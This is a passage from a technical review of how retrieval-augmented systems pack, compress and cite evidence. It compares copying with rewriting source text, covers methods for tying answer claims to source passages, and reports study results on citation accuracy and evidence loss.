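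Dependencies in tables are easier to find, since a cell needs its column header and row label, but packers often lose them. Hua and colleagues found that 31% of the quoted table cells they located in stored chunks were in chunks without the table's leading column headers. Their packer adds the page title, section and headers to each row it selects. Replacing one of three retrieved chunks with selected rows and paragraphs raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points without this context and by 4.6 points with it. An entry that combines a header with a row from the middle of a table needs separate offsets for each, because the two are not adjacent in the source.

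### Where the evidence disappears

In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, the old packer dropped the answer text in 118 of 221 cases. The repaired packer kept it every time, even under the stricter whole-word count. But the old packer had different budget settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the repair. The developers also ran the tests themselves, on questions they had constructed. They no longer have the question-by-question record of the original 8,000-token run, only one from a separate run at 4,000 tokens, in which the repaired packer kept the answer text in 218 of 221 cases. A later rerun at 8,000 tokens, with newer code, gave the same totals as the original.

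Bala's results suggest that losses of this kind also lower accuracy. When the retriever had found every necessary document, packing still lost the answer's wording 27% of the time. The model's answer matched the reference exactly in 50% of cases where the wording survived and in 11% where it did not. Some of the 27% were paraphrases that the string match missed, and the cases that lost the wording may have been harder in other ways.

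Hua and colleagues traced the evidence further back, to the original web page. For 5,883 questions, a grading model was able to quote fragments of the source Wikipedia page that supported the reference answer. The researchers then searched for those fragments at every stage. The evidence reached the answering model for 59.5% of these questions. For another 16.5%, or 972 questions, a stored chunk contained the evidence but a later step dropped it. Just over half of those losses happened at the last step, when the system passed on only the top three chunks.

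For a further 20.3%, the quoted wording was not in any stored chunk. Most paragraph text in this group had survived with different punctuation or spacing, but for 449 questions at least one fragment was actually missing. In 81% of these, the missing fragment was a table cell, table header or caption. For example, the Wikipedia page for *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory* lists two producers in its information box. The extraction software dropped the list and left "Produced by" blank, and the model gave the director's name instead. A packer's omission record would not reveal this, because the producers' names never became a segment.

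Hua and colleagues tested how much missing evidence mattered on 715 questions for which one stored chunk contained all the evidence but the model had not received it. When they replaced the third chunk in the model's input with that one, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 78.5%, with 226 answers corrected and 16 made wrong. The new chunk was 71 tokens longer on average, which is too little to explain the change. As a control, they tried a different chunk of similar length from the same page, for the 667 questions where one existed. Correct answers rose from 339 to 353 with the control chunk and to 522 with the evidence chunk, so the right page helped little without the right passage.

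This experiment used the reference answer to choose the chunk, which a working system can't do. Hua and colleagues' packer, which didn't have the reference answer, reached 65.0% on the 715 questions. The evidence chunk produced 96 more correct answers than the packer. For 61 of these, the evidence was on a page the packer had not opened. A better packer might recover the other 35. A larger budget would help less, since raising it from 3,000 to 12,000 tokens of ordinary chunks improved accuracy by only 2.1 points across all 7,851 test questions.

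### Why more evidence can give worse answers

Pardawala and colleagues measured both evidence recall and answer accuracy on the same packed texts. Evidence recall is the share of the marked evidence that remains after selection. It differs from citation recall, which concerns the sources cited for a statement. The researchers used budgets of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and also 128,000 tokens for the longer sources. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning turned off, answered every question three times.

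The table covers three of the four question sets at the smallest budget. In BABILong, a few facts are hidden in the text of long books. In the version of NoLiMa used here, the hidden text is one sentence that shares few words with the question. LongMemEval consists of questions about past conversations. BM25 ranks chunks by the words they share with the question, and dense retrieval ranks them by comparing numerical representations of meaning. Provence ranks chunks and deletes sentences that look irrelevant.

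| Method, 32,000-token budget | BABILong: recall / accuracy | NoLiMa: recall / accuracy | LongMemEval: recall / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, no budget | 100% / 31.1% | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 63.2% |
| BM25 | 83.8% / 46.2% | 26.4% / 3.1% | 94.0% / 68.1% |
| Dense retrieval | 32.9% / 30.3% | 64.1% / 4.6% | 96.7% / 71.1% |
| Provence | 75.0% / 48.1% | 33.2% / 27.4% | 3.6% / 66.6% |

BM25 keeps the most evidence when the question and the evidence use the same words, but dense retrieval does better on NoLiMa, where the wording differs.

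The two measures also rank the methods differently, partly because of how the researchers scored recall. For methods that change the text, evidence counts only if it survives word for word, so a low score does not mean that the information is gone. Provence's recall on LongMemEval is 3.6% because it often cuts sentences out of a conversation turn, yet the model still answered two-thirds of the questions correctly.

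Recall also doesn't account for the other text in the package. On NoLiMa, dense retrieval kept the hidden sentence about twice as often as Provence, but the model's accuracy was much lower. Provence passed on about 0.5% of the source, roughly 640 tokens, whereas dense retrieval filled most of its 32,000-token budget. The model scored zero on this set when given no text, so its correct answers probably depended on the hidden sentence. If so, it used the sentence in about 83% of the cases where Provence had kept it (27.4 accuracy ÷ 33.2 recall) and about 7% of the cases where dense retrieval had.

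This also explains how a short selection can beat the full text, even though the full text contains all the evidence. On BABILong, BM25 beat the full text by 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 20. Raising its budget from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens increased recall from 83.8% to 92.1% but reduced accuracy from 46.2% to 39.5%, because the larger budget added a little more evidence and much more unrelated book text. A stronger model would probably lose less accuracy from the extra text, so these gaps may be smaller in current systems.

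With small packages, missing evidence can matter more than clutter. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems and baselines on 2,099 questions about essays by five Chinese writers. Evidence recall and answer correctness had a correlation of 0.96 across averages for each system and question type. In one system, retrieving 15 passages instead of 5 cut the relevant share from 20.8% to 9.9%, but raised recall from 67.2% to 76.7% and the correctness score from 54.8 to 61.4. The same system found 91.0% of the evidence when one document was enough, but only 31.9% when the answer needed three or more.

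The results probably differ from those in *CoRA-Bench* because the starting points differ. Going from 5 passages to 15 adds a lot of missing evidence, whereas a 32,000-token package may already contain most of what the retriever can find. An operator can look for the turning point by testing several budgets with the actual answering model, and should not require the packer to use the whole budget.

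## Copying evidence compared with rewriting it

The packer described so far leaves segments out but never changes the wording of those it keeps. To save more space, many systems delete words inside sentences or have a language model write a summary. According to *EffComp* (2026), which presents a sentence-selection method, compressors that copy parts of the source often make it only two to seven times shorter. A summary can be much shorter, but its wording may appear nowhere in the source, in which case an exact-match test can't verify it.

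### What remains of the source link

The table shows the two pump rules shortened in four ways. The last column shows what an auditor could learn from a link stored with each result.

| Method | Text the answering model reads | What a stored link establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence selection | "Logs for pumps installed before 2019 must be kept for seven years." | The source has this sentence at 45–111 |
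| Token pruning | "Logs pumps before 2019 kept seven years." | The source has these words in this order, at five separate positions |
| Summarising | "Pump inspection logs must be kept for five to seven years." | The summariser received these segments |
| Merging duplicates | One sentence from a group of similar ones | The source has this sentence, and the other cited sentences share many of its words |

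Token pruning deletes words that a small model scores as unimportant. The packer can still store exact offsets for the remaining words, here 45–49, 54–59, 70–81, 90–94 and 99–111, and every piece will match the source. But the pieces would still match if the pruner also deleted "before", leaving "Logs pumps 2019 kept seven years", which reads like a rule for pumps installed in 2019.

The summary in the table is wrong because it gives a range, while the company has two fixed periods. The owner of a pump installed in 2015 might conclude from it that five years is enough. The summary's identifiers are still correct, since the summariser worked from the two sentences they identify.

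Merging removes repetition while keeping track of the sources that agree. In Mody's version, software compares sentences by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. It groups sentences that score at least 0.5. The model receives only the most relevant sentence in each group, word for word, and a citation to that sentence counts as a citation to every sentence in the group. The two pump rules share 6 of 13 words, a score of 0.46, so the software keeps them separate. Suppose the collection also holds a later edition with "ten years" instead of "five". The earlier and later sentences share 7 of 9 words, a score of 0.78, so the software merges them. A citation for "five years" then also points to a sentence that requires ten. Mody's software has a guard for negation, but it probably wouldn't catch a changed number.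 A packer for regulations should not merge sentences whose numbers or dates differ.

Soft compression leaves no text to quote, because it converts a passage into numerical representations that the model reads in place of words. In *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, xRAG. It compresses a whole text into a single token, so an auditor can at best link an answer to a whole document. When the researchers asked the model to reconstruct unfamiliar texts from that token, it recovered only 28% of the names and other entities. They also used a language model to score how well the original text supported the claims in each answer. On questions about a Wikipedia section, the average score was 0.93 with the full text, 0.49 with token pruning and 0.45 with xRAG. The answering model was an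 older 7-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might do better with pruned text.

### Agreement with the summary and support from the source

Mody ran all four methods through the same pipeline, along with no compression and reranking, which keeps only the top-ranked candidates. There were two question sets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, each with five retrieved passages. QASPER has questions about research papers, and the compressors worked on the whole paper. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote every answer. Each compressor had budgets of a half, a quarter, a tenth and a twentieth of the text. The comparison covers the 944 ASQA and 976 QASPER questions completed in every setting.

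Sentence selection and merging produced text with links to its sources. The summariser (RECOMP) and the token pruner (LLMLingua-2) did not, so Mody had to recover the links afterwards. For each piece of compressed text, software picked the ten source sentences with the most similar wording and checked each one with an entailment model. Any sentence that entailed the whole piece by itself counted as a source. If none did, a citation to that piece scored zero against the source.

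The table gives the results at the one-quarter budget. Emitted precision is citation precision measured against the text the model saw, and source precision is measured against the declared or recovered source sentences. Answer quality is measured by string match with the reference answers.

| Method | ASQA text kept | ASQA precision: emitted / source | ASQA answer quality | QASPER precision: emitted / source |
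|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Reranking | 20% | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.39 / 0.39 |
| Sentence selection | 26% | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.43 / 0.43 |
| Merging duplicates | 26% | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.46 / 0.46 |
| Summarising | 8% | 0.86 / 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.06 |
| Token pruning | 26% | 0.53 / 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.11 |

The summariser has by far the highest emitted precision on ASQA of any method in the table, but nearly the lowest source precision. High emitted precision is probably easy to achieve here, because a model given only a short summary will mostly repeat it.

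The summariser kept about 8% of the text at most of the budgets, so the row for sentence selection is not an equal comparison. At the one-tenth budget, sentence selection kept 11% and its source precision was again 0.49, but its answer quality was 0.19, well below the summariser's 0.29. At similar lengths, summaries gave better answers than copied sentences, which is an argument for rewriting, but those answers were much harder to trace.

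Answer quality on ASQA fell steadily as sentence selection tightened, from 0.34 with the full text to 0.32, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.15 at the smallest budget. Source precision at those four budgets was 0.43, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.42, so an operator who watched only the citation scores would have missed most of the decline. On QASPER, source precision rose as selection tightened, from 0.35 at half the text to 0.49 at a twentieth.

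The other two copying methods showed no reliable advantage. Reranking raised precision on ASQA and lowered it on QASPER. Merging clearly beat plain sentence selection in only one of eight comparisons, on QASPER with half the text kept (0.42 against 0.35).

Mody also checked the claims in each answer instead of its citations. For the summariser on ASQA, 17% of claims lacked support when the checker used the summaries, and 88% when it used the recovered sources. The figure was 100% when the checker accepted only declared links, but only because it then rejected any claim without one.

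#### How far to trust the source scores

A low source score does not prove that support is absent, because it can come from a failed search or a mistake by the entailment model as well as from a bad summary. For example, the summary behind the Virginia state parks answer in the first section reads "Virginia has 34 state parks and 17 state forests...". If one retrieved sentence gives the number of parks and another the number of forests, neither entails the whole summary, so recovery fails even though the sources together support it. The search can also miss a paraphrase because it picks its ten candidates by wording.

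Another of Mody's examples would be difficult for any search. The model answered that the retrieved documents do not mention a certain killer, and cited a summary containing the same statement. A single sentence cannot show that something is missing from five passages, so an auditor would have to read all of them.

For the summariser, recovery found a source for about 41% of the compressed text on ASQA. When Mody varied the entailment threshold from 0.3 to 0.8, the summariser's source precision stayed between 0.15 and 0.08. But the same entailment model selected the recovered sentences and scored the citations, so an error in the first step could affect the second.

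As a check, Mody rescored 100 questions from each set with a different and larger entailment model, TRUE T5-XXL. On ASQA, the summariser's emitted precision was 0.78, while its source precision was 0.13 with the original recovered links and 0.14 when TRUE also chose the links. On QASPER, emitted precision was 0.44, and source precision was 0.01 and 0.03 respectively. The gap therefore appears with both evaluators. But the two models often disagreed about pruned text. On QASPER they gave the same verdict on only 50.3% of 1,000 candidate sources for pruned text, so the exact scores for token pruning deserve little confidence.

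No human judged whether the sources supported the answers, and one 7-billion-parameter model wrote all of them. A stronger model might cite better, but it could not restore a link that the compressor never stored. The links were missing partly because of a design choice. Mody's pipeline did not record which tokens LLMLingua-2 had kept, although the pruner copies them from the source, or which sentences RECOMP had summarised. Recording those links would have removed the need to search for them, but it would not have made the summaries accurate. Mody's experiment cannot separate the effect of missing links from that of inaccurate summaries.

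According to Mody, *Efficiency vs. Verifiability in Evidence-Aware RAG* (Li, Peng and Chen, 2026) had already found that compression weakened the link between citations and sources more than it reduced answer quality. The paper tested two compression methods, LLMLingua-2 and cutting off the end of the text, on Self-RAG, an earlier question-answering system, using the ASQA question set. Mody acknowledges the overlap and presents the later study as covering more compressors and a second question set.

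### Copying can lose the meaning too

An exact copy can mislead if it omits an exception or leaves a reference unexplained. *Relevant but Incomplete* calls the second problem "referential dangling". For example, a package might contain "It must be replaced every two years" without the sentence that identifies "it". One commenter on the paper suggests keeping a small glossary of names, definitions and identifiers outside the compression budget.

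Compression can also drop qualifiers. Man, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *KEEP-Bench* by checking the compressed text instead of the answers. In 1,364 of their cases, one step of the reasoning holds only under a stated condition, like the pump rule that applies only before 2019. They invented the names in these cases so that a compressor could not fill gaps from memory. A case counts as a success only if the compressed text states or clearly implies every necessary fact, including the condition.

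| Compressor | How it works | Kept the condition | Kept everything needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECOMP (extractive) | Copies | 19.4% | 2.5% |
| EXIT | Copies | 25.1% | 4.5% |
| RECOMP (abstractive) | Rewrites | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| BRIEF-Pro | Rewrites | 61.6% | 19.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewrites | 83.5% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Rewrites | 85.2% | 71.2% |

The best general models kept far more than the dedicated copying compressors, and in less space. Gemma's output was 27 times shorter than the source, while the output of the two copying compressors was about 12 or 13 times shorter. The strength of the model seems to matter more here than whether it copies or rewrites. Man and colleagues gave the general models instructions about what to preserve and worked examples of each kind of case, so a general-purpose summariser without this help would probably do worse. Even with it, Gemma lost something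 necessary in more than a quarter of the cases, though the sources were only about 2,500 tokens long.

A strong model can name the segments or offsets worth keeping, and a program can copy them. This lets an operator use the model's judgement and still keep exact links.

### A correct identifier on a distorted note

The WING-II team's entry in TREC 2025 shows how a rewritten note can end up cited under its source's identifier. Li and Yu describe the pipeline in *Submodular Evidence Selection for Grounded Answer Generation in TREC RAG 2025*. It starts from 100 segments supplied by the organisers and selects 24 that are relevant and differ in content. Two small models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, then rewrite each segment as an "evidence card" of one or two sentences and at most 55 words. A larger model reads the cards and writes six to ten sentences, each citing at least one card. A program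 then replaces the card citations with references to the underlying segments.

Before that, the program checks how many words each answer sentence shares with its cards, and repairs weak citations. It does not compare the answer with the segments. If a card turned the pump rules into "five to seven years", an answer that repeated the card would pass, even though the published citation would lead to two original sentences that contain no range. This is harder to notice than the Virginia case, where readers could see that the citation led only to a summary. Here the citation leads to a real source, and readers have no sign that the model wrote the answer from the card instead.

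Li and Yu did not measure how often the cards distorted their segments, but they also entered a version whose cards copy up to two sentences from the segment, chosen for word overlap with the question. Simple rules then turn parts of those sentences into an answer. The organisers' support score gives a sentence 1 if its cited passage fully supports it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. After a final rewrite for style, the copying version averaged 0.843 and the version with rewritten cards 0.690. On a strict measure of how many essential facts the answer covered, the copying version scored lower, 0.17 against 0.35.

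This fits Mody's pattern, in which copying gives better support and rewriting gives better answers, but the evidence is weak. The support scores cover 17 topics for one version and 14 for the other, and the versions also write the answer differently, so the cards may not have caused the lower support score.

Researchers have proposed several ways to tie condensed text more closely to its sources, and Mody mentions two without testing them. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, links each claim in a multi-document summary to its sources, which gives the auditor less to read than a link covering the whole summary. EMBER (2026), by Li, Banerjee and Che, concerns which evidence an agent's memory should retain when space is limited.

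### Checking a fact before deleting its source

The best time to check a rewritten fact is while the source text is still at hand. *CoEM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system built around this idea. The model reads a very long input in chunks of 5,000 tokens and cannot go back to earlier ones. Between chunks it carries only 1,024 tokens of memory, with 768 for short facts in its own words and 256 for exact excerpts whose importance is still unclear.

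When a new chunk arrives, the model can do one of three things with each waiting excerpt:

- **Keep** it unchanged.
- **Drop** it.
- **Promote** it, which means proposing a short fact to replace it.

A promotion has to pass two checks. A program first confirms that every cited excerpt is still available and matches the source exactly. It then joins the excerpts into a premise S and runs a small entailment model on S and the proposed fact f. The fact enters memory only if

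P(S entails f) ≥ 0.90

and there is room for it. Only then does the program release the excerpt. If the check fails, the excerpt normally stays, although the program may have to drop it later to make space. Rewording or merging old facts counts as proposing a new fact, so the model may do it only while the supporting excerpts are available. Otherwise it must leave the old fact as it is or delete it. This rule prevents a fact from drifting a little further from its source with each revision.

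Li and colleagues tested the check and the waiting period separately. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents, with 800 documents as input. Answer F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| When the model rewrites | Entailment check | Answer F1 | Accepted facts that their sources support |
|---|---|---|---|
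| At once | No | 73.4 | 85.2% |
| At once | Yes | 77.2 | 95.7% |
| After waiting | No | 81.5 | 86.7% |
| After waiting | Yes | 85.5 | 97.2% |

The check raised the share of supported facts by 10.5 percentage points whether or not the model waited. Waiting raised that share by only 1.5 points but improved the answers by about 8. The check therefore keeps out facts that the source does not support, while waiting helps the model keep the right ones. Li and colleagues found that in 32% to 45% of sampled questions, the relevance of a piece of evidence became clear only after later text arrived. A second question set gave the same pattern.

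An entailment check can catch additions and changes made in rewriting, but not omissions. Suppose the excerpt contains both pump rules and the model proposes "Inspection logs must be kept for five years." The excerpt's first sentence entails this, so the fact passes, and the exception is lost when the excerpt is discarded. A packer could reduce this risk by requiring the note to keep every number, date and condition in the excerpt, or by copying the excerpt instead.

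Each accepted fact also keeps the chunk number and token offsets of its sources. If the model later needs a detail that the fact omits, it cannot use these to recover it, because the source text has been deleted. An auditor can use the offsets to find the source passage if the operator has saved the original document elsewhere and the auditor has the same tokenizer.

### Keeping the originals outside the prompt

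The other remedy is to shorten only the text in the prompt. The program stores the original in an archive outside the prompt, where it uses none of the token budget. The program then gives the model a note with the record's identifier and puts the original back in the prompt when needed.

*Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that fix software. The agent's notes list its current facts, guesses and tasks, each linked to the records of the actions and observations behind it. Records the agent has dealt with leave the prompt but stay in the archive. In one example, an agent inspects a system at step 6, attributes a failure to a particular setting, changes the system and marks the work as complete. When a test fails at step 24, an ordinary program retrieves the observation from step 6, so the agent can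 reconsider its diagnosis using what it originally saw.

They compared four rules for choosing which records to bring back, using the same 150 programming tasks three times and the same evidence limit:

| Records brought back | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Those linked to current notes | 80.0% |
| The most recent | 80.9% |
| Those that share words with the current situation | 83.3% |
| Those linked to current notes and, after a failure or change of mind, to completed work | 86.9% |

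Links to the current notes did no better than recency or a word search. The gain came from reopening old evidence at the right moment. The records the full system retrieved were 18 steps old on average, so a window of recent text would have missed many of them.

It is less clear how this applies to answering questions from documents. A programming agent can learn from a failed test that one of its conclusions may be wrong, but a question-answering model that reads the note "five to seven years" has no reason to look up the original. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their links keep the evidence available but don't verify that it entails the note. A question-answering system can check without waiting for a sign of error, by fetching the originals behind every note that a draft answer cites and comparing the draft with them before anyone sees it.

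In *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose separately for each field of a record whether the model sees its exact value, a summary, a pointer to the stored original, or nothing. The choice depends on what later steps will do with the field, and the program keeps the original in every case. If several steps need the same field, the model sees the form required by the most demanding step. If one step needs a summary and another needs a pointer, and neither form is enough for both, the model sees the exact value. It also sees the exact value when the field's later use is uncertain.

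This suggests that an evidence package should copy whatever an answer is likely to repeat, such as the retention period and the 2019 cut-off date. A pointer with a short description could stand in for a long appendix of past inspections. If a question depends on one of those inspections, the program can fetch the appendix and copy the relevant sentence into the package as a new entry, with its own offsets and snippet.

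## How an answer's claims are tied to package entries

Once the package is in the prompt, the system has to connect each statement in the answer to the entries that support it. Suppose the package contains the five-year rule as E1, the seven-year exception as E2, and a row from an equipment register, "Pump P-14, installed 2015," as E3. An employee asks how long to keep the inspection logs for P-14. The answer is seven years, and it needs to cite E2 for the exception and E3 for the installation date.

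### Three procedures

The simplest procedure is for the model to cite while writing. The program labels the entries and tells the model to cite them, and the model adds one or more labels after each statement. The program then resolves each label to its full record. The label in the answer is the only record of the link, so if the model omits or misplaces it, the auditor can't trace the statement to its entry. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes adds a recap with no citations and that GPT-4.1 mini tends to put its citations at the end of the answer.

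A system can instead select the evidence first. The model reads the package and lists the entries it needs, the program checks that they exist, and the model then writes each statement from the selected entries. The record includes this list, so an auditor who finds only E1 in it knows that the error came before the writing step. If the model overlooks E3 when selecting, the writing step has no installation date and may apply the five-year rule. The model can also add a detail from memory, and the statement will still carry the citations of the selected entries. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, note that selecting first ties the answer strictly to its evidence but takes several model calls.

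The third procedure is to cite afterwards. The model writes a draft without citations, a program splits it into statements, and a search or another model call looks for entries that match each statement. The record is a list of these inferred matches, perhaps with similarity scores. A word search favours entries that share words with the statement. For "The logs for P-14 must be kept for seven years", it would probably return E2 and E1 but not E3, which shares only the pump's name. The search may also find support for a statement that the model didn't take from the package.

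### Citing while writing or afterwards

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets: ALCE (Gao and colleagues' benchmark), LongBench-Cite (long documents), REASONS (scientific papers) and FEVER (factual claims to verify). All but one of the methods used Llama-3.1-8B.

They scored citations against a reference list, not with an entailment model. Coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer. Correctness is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall, which is low if either is low. The table gives coverage first, then correctness.

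| Dataset | Plain retrieval, while writing | Plain retrieval, afterwards | Advanced method, while writing | Advanced method, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 34% / 32% | 62% / 34% | 37% / 21% | 75% / 42% |
| LongBench-Cite | 58% / 17% | 78% / 9% | 65% / 12% | 78% / 12% |
| REASONS | 80% / 28% | 81% / 27% | 97% / 27% | 99% / 26% |
| FEVER | 70% / 77% | 75% / 67% | 27% / 94% | 74% / 77% |

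With plain retrieval, adding citations after the answer was written gave higher coverage on all four datasets and lower correctness on three. With the advanced methods, the trade-off was clear only on FEVER, and on ALCE citing afterwards was better on both measures. The plain methods are the better test of timing because the advanced ones also differ in other ways. One reasons step by step before it cites, and the other repeatedly retrieves and verifies evidence.

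Saxena and colleagues recommend citing after the answer is written for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most. Their evidence for this is fairly weak. They define coverage and recall in almost the same way, yet report 75% coverage and 32% recall on ALCE for the advanced method that cites afterwards. They also report that citing afterwards reached 88% correctness on ALCE without retrieval but 34% with it, which is hard to believe and which they don't explain. Neither procedure was reliable with this small model. Human judges found citations that were fabricated or outside the reference collection in 41% of cases when the model cited while writing and 37% when it cited afterwards.

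### Correcting the citations

An operator can combine the two procedures by letting the model cite while writing and then having a program correct the labels. Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *CiteFix*, developed several such methods for a commercial product. Human auditors had found that about 80% of one model's unverifiable facts were in the retrieved documents after all, but the model had cited the wrong ones. The correction works as follows:

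1. Split the answer at its citation markers, so that each piece of text goes with the citations that follow it.
2. Count the citations for that piece.
3. Score every retrieved document for its similarity to the piece.
4. Replace the citations with the same number of top-scoring documents.

One version of the score weights shared words at 0.8 and the document's relevance to the question at 0.2. It raised the model's overall accuracy, which also depends on the answer's completeness and relevance, by a relative 15.5%. But the same method made another model that already cited well perform worse, cutting its lead over the first model's uncorrected score from 21% to 10.5%. The test had only 50 questions, and Maheshwari and colleagues do not name the commercial models.

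The pump rules show how a correction can introduce an error. Suppose the model writes "Inspection logs must be kept for seven years" and correctly cites E2. The statement shares seven distinct words with E2 and seven with E1. If the retriever ranks E1 higher because E1 mentions inspection logs, the program will replace the correct citation with one to E1, the five-year rule. The method also keeps the number of citations fixed, so an invented fact keeps a citation, and a statement that needs two sources but cites only one doesn't gain the second. It would be safer to replace a citation only when it fails a support check, and to keep the old label in the record.

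Missing second sources are common. Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish wrong answers from right answers with incomplete citations. For the right answers, they measured how much of the necessary evidence the models cited. GPT-5.2 cited all of it when one document was enough, but 87.0% on MuSiQue, where each question needs two to four documents. Llama 3.3 70B cited 49.1% on MuSiQue. Models usually cited the document that contains the answer's wording and were more likely to miss the documents needed for earlier steps, as when an answer cites E2 without E3.

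Buchmann and Gurevych improved the citations of six models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, by combining the model's own citations, a retriever's scores, and attention values, which are internal weights that the model gives to different parts of its input. The retriever was better at finding the earlier steps, partly because it could also search with the question.

### A short label or a copied quotation

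When the model cites by label, the program inserts the quoted text, so the quotation is always exact. Anthropic's citation feature works this way, but the model can still leave a citation out. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking for only JSON may produce few or no citations.

A closed list of labels rules out nonexistent sources, which can occur when a system writes web addresses from memory, as *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out. Connecting the model to a database is not enough to rule them out, because the model may corrupt the records while processing them, according to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026).

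A valid but wrong label, such as E1 for the seven-year rule, is harder to notice because the program will return an exact copy of the wrong rule. If the model must also supply a quotation, the program can check whether it appears in the cited entry. If the citation names E1 but quotes "seven years", the program can report the mismatch without judging what the text means. A quotation can also point to a few words inside a long entry.

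The drawback is that models make copying errors. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarise long texts and support the summaries with copied passages of any length. Only 44% of the passages from Llama 3.1 8B and 11% of those from GPT-4o mini appeared word for word in the source. Most of the others were altered rather than invented, since at least half the text in 96% of GPT-4o mini's passages matched one continuous stretch of the source.

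The models also had trouble citing the passages they had extracted. On questions about science-fiction stories, Llama 3.1 8B scored 17 out of 100 for how relevant its cited passages were to the summary's sentences, and GPT-4o mini scored 43. Training on 2,352 synthetic documents raised Llama's relevance score to 35 and its share of exact copies to 78%. Wright and colleagues found that models tended to overlook evidence in the middle of a text, and that training made them use more of it.

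Larger recent models mostly copy quotations accurately. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with relevant sections of four clinical guidelines. Each claim had to include a section identifier and a verbatim quotation. The table shows seven of the models. The third column counts a quotation as a match even if its formatting differs or it has an ellipsis in the middle.

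| Model | Quotations copied exactly | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims that their quotations fully support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.0% | 97.6% | 72.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% |

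#### What to do with an inexact quotation

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tests three remedies for models that copy badly, under the name FullCite. Each citation consists of a document identifier and a snippet. The first version only asks for exact copying in the prompt. The second restricts the model's choice of tokens so that the snippet can only contain text from the document. The third lets the model write freely, then replaces an inexact snippet with the most similar passage in the cited document if their Jaccard overlap is high enough (a threshold of 0.7 worked best).

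They tested only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The scores measure how well the cited snippets match reference snippets, out of 100.

| Question set and model | Prompt only | Restricted tokens | Replacement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Qwen | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| ASQA, Gemma | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| BioASQ, Qwen | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| BioASQ, Gemma | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
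| ExpertQA, Qwen | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| ExpertQA, Gemma | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Replacement scored best in every row except Gemma on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. But an ordinary system that wrote the answer first and then searched for evidence scored higher on ASQA (75.1) and ExpertQA (32.7), but not on BioASQ (16.8). On ASQA, about 40% of attempts under the two stricter versions still failed after three retries, and the system declined to answer. Exact copying also doesn't ensure a good choice of source. On BioASQ, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of the five documents.

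Replacing the model's quotation with the correct wording can hide a mistake. If the model quotes E1 with "ten years" instead of "five", the overlap is still above 0.7, so the program would make the replacement, and the record would not show that the model got the number wrong. The program should store the model's version next to the corrected one and, as with merging duplicates, treat a different number or date as a mismatch.

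### Citations that are too narrow or too broad

Exact quotations often leave out part of the evidence. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin during pregnancy from 12 weeks' gestation. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but did not mention the 12 weeks. Most claims without full support have gaps like this. Opus 5 scored lower than GPT-5.4, partly because it writes longer sentences, but it also scored lower on sentences of similar length.

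The missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had read. When another model searched those sections for better quotations, the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1% for Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 92.7% for GPT-5.4. Telling the model that its quotations must support every point in the sentence is simpler and improved the results for most models, but it did not fully solve the problem.

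Labels have the same problem when each one covers a single sentence. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into units of 1 to 32 sentences and compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. For statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, Llama 3.3 70B's citation score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.37 with one-sentence units and 0.67 with eight-sentence units. Units of four to eight sentences were usually best for all four models, and answer quality hardly changed with unit size. One reason single-sentence units do worse is that a sentence may refer to a person named only in the previous sentence.

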